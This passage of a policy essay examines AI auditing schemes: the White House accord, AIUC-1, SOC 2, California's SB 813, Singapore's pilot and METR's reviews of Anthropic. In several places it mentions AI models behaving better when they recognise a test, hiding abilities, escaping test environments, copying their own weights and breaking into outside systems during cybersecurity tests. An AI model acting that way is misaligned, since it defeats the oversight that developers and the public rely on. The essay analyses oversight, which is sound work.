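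The accord also creates no legal duties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". The article also reports that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised them before. The signatories did accept that writing the steps into law might later make sense.

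### The deadlines and the standards behind them

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, which the White House then published. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls.
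- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline it faces without anyone outside the company having assessed any of its controls.

The word "standards" could also mislead. The standards due in January are each company's own, not consensus standards like those of BSI or ISO.

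This affects what an audit can find, because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" (wording reproduced in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026), and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a developer's standard requires software to alert a member of staff within 24 hours if an AI agent leaves its test environment. The auditor examines 40 alerts, finds that all arrived in time, and reports that the control works. But an escaped agent might break into another company's network in an hour, so the control would be nearly useless even though the report was accurate.

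A consensus committee might also have settled on 24 hours, but security researchers and customers would have had a chance to object first.

The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set shared standards as models improve. A shared document would be better than six private ones, because each company would find it harder to choose a limit it already meets. But AI developers and a chipmaker would still write it, without the consumer groups, unions and foreign experts who at least have a place on the formal committees.

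Hiring the auditors a month before the standards are due would let an auditor warn a company that its draft is weak, but the auditor would then have to assess rules it had helped to write.

### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The accord names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out. It also does not say what qualifications auditors need. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, and a customer would have trouble telling which was more rigorous. An auditor might have designed the controls it checks, or agreed to leave the biggest risks out of the assessment.

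Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, and independent review of their work. Assessors would disclose their commercial relationships with a developer before they start, and their reports would list what they had not examined. A-LIGN, another audit firm, agrees in a commentary that the accord needs rules for auditors. According to Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a credible market would also keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

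Both firms sell audits and would benefit from rules that required accreditation, since they already have it for other work. Such rules might shut out small research groups such as METR that know more about testing models for dangerous capabilities. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors know how to examine controls and evidence. Desai concedes that neither kind of expertise is enough alone.

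Anyone can confirm the gap by reading the two pages, even though the critics who sell audits have an interest in pointing it out. People who don't sell audits have also criticised the accord, on broader grounds. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, so better rules for auditors would not satisfy him.

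Neither the administration nor the companies seem to have answered the auditors directly. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports the vice president as saying that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. On the day of the signing, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". His remark is the closest thing to a reply, and it suggests that the companies might define independence later, at their regular meetings. The White House statement of 3 December, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that the companies will hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". That wording makes the auditor's job harder to define, because monitoring a model's safety is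 a much bigger task than checking a company's controls.

The task force could still fill the gap. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and used to run the SEC, which supervises the PCAOB. He probably knows more about overseeing auditors than most people in government.

If an auditor finds a serious fault, the accord leaves the company to fix it and the company's own board to make sure it does. The auditor has no duty to tell the public or the government. The task force has separately told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord has no penalties, so it is unclear what penalty could follow. A company that falsely told the public it had been independently audited might be liable for deception, as TRUSTe allegedly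 was over its website reviews. But an undemanding audit by a friendly firm would probably not count as deception.

### AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents

The best-developed American standard for testing AI products comes from an insurance business. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the insurer that employs Trout, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 for companies that sell AI agents. Its requirements fall under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Some of them resemble ISO/IEC 42001, such as having a plan for what to do when an agent fails. Others require an outside tester to try out the agent itself. The tester checks whether:

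- hostile users can manipulate it into breaking its instructions;
- it gives harmful answers, or strays into subjects it should not discuss;
- it makes up facts;
- it misuses its tools, for example by issuing a refund without permission.

The testers must repeat this work at least every three months, and a certificate lasts a year. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter.

AIUC-1 would have given the energy supplier a better chance of preventing its accident. ISO auditors read the supplier's records, but AIUC-1 testers would have questioned the agent itself. If the developer of the underlying model had updated it in March, the next round of tests would have covered the new version by June at the latest. The tests might still have missed the carbon monoxide problem, because the company helps define which risks matter for its agent. Someone would have had to think of a customer who describes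 the symptoms of poisoning without recognising them.

AIUC-1 is also meant for finished products, so it barely covers how a frontier developer trains a model or protects it from theft. Under its "society" requirements, companies must prevent their agents from helping with cyberattacks or catastrophic misuse. But an agent that answers questions about electricity bills can easily meet these requirements, and a pass doesn't show whether the underlying model would be dangerous if someone else used it.

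AIUC-1 is unusual because it is linked to insurance. AIUC sells cover for losses that AI agents cause, and uses the audit and the tests to decide what it can insure and at what price. In early 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced insurance for its voice agents based on this certification. Like the fire insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories, AIUC has a reason to want strict tests. But it has few claims so far to compare with the test results, so its prices must rest largely on the tests.

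This incentive is weaker in two cases. A company can get the certificate without buying the insurance, and AIUC then earns money from the standard without carrying any of the risk. And if other insurers back the policies, as is common for a young insurance business, AIUC may bear only part of the loss when its tests fail.

### What SOC 2 adds

Many American companies already ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, which cover security, availability, reliable processing, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, and the supplier chooses which others to include. An accounting firm examines the supplier's controls and gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are well designed on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period,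 usually several months.

For an AI agent, a SOC 2 accountant might check that only authorised staff can change the agent's instructions and that the company logs every change. These checks are useful, but an agent that passes them can still give bad advice. AIUC-1 is generally stronger on the agent's behaviour, which its testers study, than on such controls. To combine these strengths, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering in 2026. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells this kind of assurance, calls it a promising step.

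The pairing could spread AI testing quickly, because purchasing departments already ask for SOC 2. It also brings in accountants, who must be licensed and follow professional rules on independence. But the supplier still chooses and pays the accountant, and accounting firms review one another's SOC 2 work under the AICPA's peer review programme. After Enron, Congress replaced a system much like this for audits of listed companies with inspections by the PCAOB, which does not inspect SOC 2 examinations.

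A SOC 2 report usually goes only to customers and others who have agreed to keep it confidential. A bank can therefore learn a good deal about an AI agent before buying it, but the bank's customers learn only that a report exists.

### California decides who may check

California's Senate Bill 813 addresses who can be a checker, a question the accord leaves open. Under the 2025 text, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time. Each applicant would have had to submit a plan explaining how it would judge whether a developer had reduced risks to an acceptable level, monitor certified systems, and stay independent of the industry. The attorney general could have withdrawn the designation if the body lost its independence or its methods became badly out of date.

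Earlier drafts offered developers protection from liability, but accounts of the version that the governor signed in September 2026 don't mention it. The signed version still provides for the designation of independent verification organisations, which is probably more valuable. A state that decides who is competent can also remove that status later, and a developer can't simply declare a consultant of its choice independent.

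Without the legal protection, though, developers have less reason to volunteer. California may end up with well-qualified verification organisations that have few customers, unless buyers or insurers start asking for their certificates. Illinois avoided this problem by making an annual audit compulsory for large frontier developers. California's second law, AB 1405, also addresses the supply of auditors, through a register.

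### Anthropic's draft bill and Congress

Congress has passed no comparable law, although several drafts are circulating. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls one of them, the FRONTIER Act, a meaningful step forward but argues that it lacks truly independent verification. Germer also wants developers to keep records as they work, because it is too late for an auditor to reconstruct decisions months afterward.

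On 16 October, less than three weeks after the accord, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, evaluators of AI models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

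If anyone can be an evaluator, a developer can determine how strict its evaluation is by choosing who does it, and Anthropic would be one of the developers making that choice. One reasonable objection to requiring licences is that very few people can test a frontier model well, and many of them work for small non-profits, so a slow licensing office could leave developers with nobody to hire. A badly designed licence might also reward firms that are good at applying for licences. A government can set minimum qualifications and bar people with financial ties to a developer without creating a full licensing system, as California's register may come to show.

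The draft would also have overridden some state laws. If those included the laws in California and Illinois, companies could have replaced state-approved auditors with evaluators that no one had approved. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The published criticism does not seem to have changed Anthropic's position on licences.

Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. The accord's auditors will therefore start work before any federal law defines their job.

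### Singapore pairs testers with users

Singapore has no general AI law and has focused on testing methods. In 2023 its digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that develops free testing software with companies. In February 2025 the two launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They published the results that May.

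The pilot deliberately tested applications, such as a chatbot or a tool that summarises documents, rather than the models underneath. Developers and governments had already put a lot of work into testing models, but a hospital or bank needs to know whether a product works on its own documents and for its own customers. Changi General Hospital, for instance, took part with a tool for summarising medical reports. A language model might score very well on general medical questions and still leave out the sentence in a report that shows a patient should return for treatment.

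Another participant, CheckMate, is a volunteer-run service to which Singaporeans forward messages that might be scams or false rumours. It worked with Advai, a British testing firm. People try to fool services like this, so ordinary questions from honest users would be a poor test.

Each pair decided which risks mattered for its application and how to measure them. The foundation drew four practical lessons from their experience.

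The first was that choosing what to test takes real effort. Accuracy mattered to most participants, but a doctor and a bank's compliance officer mean different things by an "accurate" summary. General benchmarks helped little with this choice.

Nobody had suitable test data ready. Real records were often private, and they contained too few of the rare or hostile cases in which an application is most likely to fail. Testers had to create realistic examples, often by having a language model generate them and people check them.

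The pilot also found that testing only the final answer may not be enough. Many applications work in several steps. A chatbot might search a company's documents, select a passage, then write a reply. If it gives the wrong refund policy, a tester who can see only the reply can't tell whether it found the wrong document or misread the right one. Testing the intermediate steps shows the developer what to fix, but it requires the kind of access that British assurance firms say they struggle to get.

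The last lesson was about grading. People can't read tens of thousands of answers, so testers often had a second language model grade them. The foundation considers this necessary but warns that the grading model's instructions need careful design and that people have to compare a sample of its grades with their own. Suppose experts find 20 dangerous answers in a sample of 500, and the grading model flags only 12 of them. Its count of dangerous answers among the other 50,000 would then be far too low.

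These lessons are modest, but they come from people who had tried the work, and a standards committee could use them. The pilot can't show whether testing makes AI safer, because the participants volunteered, so they were probably more careful than average, and nobody compared them afterwards with similar organisations that had skipped the tests. The pilot also did not pass or fail products, so a customer could not use it to choose between two chatbots.

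Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025 and widened it to include AI agents. It has also used the results in a starter kit of recommended tests for common problems such as made-up facts and leaks of private data. The advantage of this approach is that Singapore tried the tests on real products before recommending them, whereas the EU set legal requirements first and is still waiting for most of the methods. The drawback is that Singaporean companies may ignore the kit.

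### The arrangements compared

| | White House Accord | AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | California's SB 813 | Singapore's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria? | Each company, perhaps later the signatories together | AIUC for the agent, the AICPA for the controls | Probably the verification organisations, under state supervision | Each pair, for one application |
| Who may check? | Any auditor or evaluator the company considers independent | Auditors approved by AIUC; licensed accounting firms for SOC 2 | Organisations that the state designates | Testing firms accepted into the pilot |
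| Who pays? | The company being audited | The company being certified | Probably the developer | The participants, with public support |
| What is published? | Nothing that the accord requires | The certificate; detailed reports normally go to customers | Apparently left to later rules | Case studies and general lessons |
| What follows a failure? | The company fixes the fault and its own board checks | No certificate, and perhaps no insurance | No certification | Nothing formal; the participant can improve the product |

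The loosest rules apply to the most powerful systems. A company that sells a customer-service agent under AIUC-1 must let outsiders test the agent every quarter against criteria the company did not write, while a signatory of the accord can write its own criteria for a frontier model. The signatories could narrow this gap without waiting for Congress. They could choose auditors that California has designated, once there are any, and publish what those auditors were allowed to examine.

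## Can auditors establish that a frontier AI system is safe?

Auditors can't yet establish that a frontier AI system is safe, even if they are independent and well paid. They can find faults and check some of a developer's claims. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed several of Anthropic's claims about catastrophic risk. It agreed that the risk was low, but more than once it found Anthropic's evidence too weak to establish this.

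### What an auditor would have to show

An engineer who certifies a circuit breaker has to show that it cuts the current at a certain load. To certify a frontier model as safe, an auditor would have to show that the chance of serious harm is acceptably small across everything people might use the model for, and will stay small until the certificate expires.

Tests cover only a tiny fraction of the requests a model may receive. If an auditor draws 1,000 requests at random from real use and the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it handles all of them safely is (1 − *p*)^1,000. This drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.3%, so after 1,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model fails less than about 3 times in 1,000. But a model that handles ten million requests a day could still fail about 30,000 times a day. The upper bound on the failure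 rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, if none fail, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a billion would take about three billion tests. Auditors also can't sample new kinds of requests that people will make in the future.

Even a model's past behaviour is hard to search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three of the four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious. That is reassuring, though an auditor might hesitate to rely on Claude to report its own misconduct.

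A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concedes that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Running more tests doesn't help if the model recognises them. Training can cause a similar problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies may simply have taught their models to do well on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to test whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended.

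Developers also change their models faster than outsiders can review them. Anthropic's August report described its models as of 15 July. METR's response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October, 97 days after that date. By then Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5, which neither document covered.

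Testing a product before its release misses dangers inside the company. In July, only Anthropic's staff could use its most capable model. The August report argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside Anthropic, where agents work close to the company's code and training, than through customers' use. METR ran a pilot assessment of this kind of risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

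Finally, even a perfect measurement of the risk wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic sets its own thresholds, and it had changed the one for AI that automates AI research since its previous report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement was partly about very small differences. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

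### What an audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, sets out a plan for auditing under these conditions. It defines an audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, such as how much computing power it used in training, and evaluating the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to information that isn't public, so an outsider's tests of a public chatbot are useful but don't count as an audit under this definition.

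The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its hardware and how it makes decisions, since a model can do harm before anyone outside the company can use it. The plan covers developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best, and mainly those that keep their models' weights private. An audit of one of their customers, such as the energy supplier with its chat agent, would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

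Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. A high level doesn't mean the model is safe, because a very thorough audit could conclude that it is dangerous.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with some non-public information | Much of what the company provides | Yes, the best of existing practice |
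| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company states | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few of the company's assumptions | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect serious deception by the company | Nothing that depends on the company's honesty | No |

Depending on the assurance level, an auditor might need to see a model's internal workings, how the company trained it, what the company uses its computing power for, and records of managers' decisions. The auditor might also interview staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 for the most advanced of them, and they want research and trials to make the top two levels possible.

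An AAL-1 audit can therefore miss a deliberate lie, as audits of the breast implant maker PIP did. Ruling out deception is much harder at an AI company, because a model might also be hiding something from the company.

An audit finding would lapse as soon as one of its stated assumptions stopped being true. For example, an auditor might conclude that an agent can't copy its own model out of the company, assuming it has no access to certain servers. If an engineer later gave the agent that access, the finding would lapse immediately. Auditors would therefore review slow-changing things such as governance periodically, carry out extra reviews after big releases or serious incidents, and use software to monitor whatever changes from day to day.

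Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation programme for auditors, with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties. An expert in network security wouldn't automatically qualify to judge tests for biological weapons. A non-profit, their AI version of the PCAOB, would oversee the auditors. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could take away an auditor's accreditation. Keeping the non-profit outside the government is supposed to let it change its methods as fast as the industry does.

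The overseer would need people who can repeat a difficult evaluation of a frontier model, and developers and auditors already compete to hire them. It would also need standards to enforce. Brundage and colleagues say that audits don't replace regulation and that somebody has to write meaningful standards first. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that could gain from the plan, including METR, Apollo Research and the insurer behind AIUC-1.

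### Cost, secrecy and concentration

Thorough audits are expensive, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some of the cost is unavoidable. They argue that the levels let people spend most where the danger is greatest, that software can do some of the work, and that one good audit could save many customers from investigating the same model separately. But they also worry that careful developers will be at a disadvantage if only they pay for audits, which is an argument for requiring every frontier developer to have one.

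Developers have good reason to fear that an auditor could leak valuable secrets. The paper points out that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their networks. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, and AI could summarise material that even they shouldn't see. The public would get a summary, while the board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report. These measures do more to protect secrets than to reassure the public, who would still have to trust the summary.

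Concentration among auditors is harder to fix. If only a few organisations can audit frontier AI, the problems they overlook will be missed across the industry. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia and subcontract work to specialists while the field grows. They also see an advantage in auditors working for several developers, because these auditors can compare developers and pass on good practice.

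Events since January support the worry about concentration, though the field is widening a little. METR has assessed four developers in its pilot, reviewed Anthropic's reports, and agreed in November to work with OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI also signed agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic has brought in SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

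### METR's October review

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the part of Anthropic's August report on the risk from misaligned models. Anthropic used a chain of eight claims to argue that the risk of catastrophe was low. Among other things, it claimed that its models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from some kinds of misalignment.

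Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the public version left out. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop METR from publishing it, but it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review was probably AAL-1 at best on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, because Anthropic supplied nearly all the evidence about itself.

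METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The examples missing from the public version also made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

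METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion about July's models and still be worried about its evidence, because that evidence becomes more important as models become more capable. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one, is misaligned, and gets past the safeguards. To use invented numbers, if there is only a 1% chance that the model is capable enough, the risk can't exceed 1%, even if an auditor knows nothing about the other two conditions. If a later model has an 80% chance of being capable enough, the company would have to show that the chance of misalignment and failed safeguards together is no more than 1.25% to keep the risk at 1%.

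METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, partly because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research in key fields. But it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic had surveyed how people used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, among other things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

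### More access, more redactions

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff can use almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. These terms are much better than those of the misalignment review.

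METR soon published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR saw far more than it had for the misalignment review but could share less of the important evidence with readers. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

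Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how it speeds up research would help its competitors do the same. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Outside scientists could have helped if they had been able to see the evidence.

OpenAI's terms are tighter in some ways. Apollo Research will have six people working there for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developer. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can, however, tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz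 welcomes the programme but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

Some critics think no amount of access would be enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, isn't really independent, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that some relationships of this kind would require accountants to withdraw from an audit.

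The criticism about authority is correct. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, although Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside. The independence problem is harder to judge. METR harshly criticized Anthropic's evidence, which suggests that friendship hasn't made it lenient, but readers can't know what it might have said about a company whose staff it didn't know. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, but that rule doesn't cover friendships.

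### What a review can do that a certificate can't

An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, would have looked for different things in the same documents. Anthropic had a method for assessing risk, recorded the results and had a process for reviewing models before using them internally. A certifier could reasonably find that this conformed to the standard, but wouldn't normally ask whether the evidence justified the claim that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely.

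METR did ask, and it published its reasons. An insurer that read the October review would learn that the risk was low mostly because the models had limited abilities. It could then decide to reassess the risk when Anthropic released a stronger model, which a certificate valid for three years would not prompt it to do.

Preparing for a review can also uncover problems. Anthropic found the fourth cybersecurity incident while assembling transcripts for METR. Preparing for a certification audit can do this too, but is less likely to if the auditor doesn't ask for records of what the model did.

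Certification does have some advantages. An accreditation body checks the certifier, the requirements are the same for every company, and a company that fails faces consequences. METR, by contrast, chose its own questions, no one accredits it, and Anthropic could have ignored its findings. A good scheme for frontier AI would need METR's questions and some of the certifier's powers.

### Should a standard certify outcomes, methods or disclosure?

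The case for certifying outcomes is that people care about whether a system harms them, and a company can't make a system safe with paperwork. This could work for the energy supplier's agent, because testers can count how often it misses an emergency. It can't yet work for catastrophes. A standard could instead certify that a model lacks some ability it would need to cause a catastrophe, which is close to METR's main reason for accepting Anthropic's conclusion. But a model might hide an ability during tests, and fewer will qualify as models improve.

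Certifying methods would make developers easier to compare without requiring agreement on a safe level of risk. Brundage and colleagues want audits to follow a standard process but let auditors choose their own measures, so that auditors don't just approve the tests a company has picked. But a standards committee may pick a bad method. If a standard had adopted Anthropic's methods in July, an auditor could truthfully have certified that Anthropic followed them, even though METR doubted that the methods would detect a higher risk.

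Some narrower methods will probably be ready sooner. For instance, evaluators can test a monitor by planting examples of misbehaviour and counting how many it detects, and a second team can repeat the test.

Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and companies' claims about it are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. A certificate would therefore create false confidence, because buyers would think it settled a question that scientists consider open. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Then companies could copy what works elsewhere, scientists with no stake in a fast release could join the debate, and readers could tell which evaluators were good.

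Brundage and colleagues would answer that people can use assurance levels and stated assumptions to judge how far to trust an audit. That should help insurers and regulators, who will read the details, but a hurried customer may notice only the word "audited". Cotra seems right about the risk of losing control of AI, but audits of information security or simple factual claims don't need to wait for the same science.

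Disclosure doesn't stop a company from releasing a model, even when the company has honestly published evidence of a serious danger. A company could also redact the most useful parts of what it publishes, as Anthropic did. Even Cotra doesn't expect complete openness, and she notes that METR didn't publish its prompts or code when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

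An auditor could still usefully certify now that a developer's public report is no more reassuring than its private one, because comparing the two doesn't require knowing how to measure the risk of catastrophe. METR has had the access to do this since at least October 2025, when its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic's August report might have failed such a check. The public version said that AI hadn't yet doubled the speed of research, while the private one, as Brinsa describes it, added that it plausibly had.

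Cotra thinks that reducing the risk to an acceptable level will probably take shared technical standards, enforced on every developer and across borders. She doesn't want disclosure to replace these stricter standards permanently, but she thinks the people who write them will need the published evidence first.
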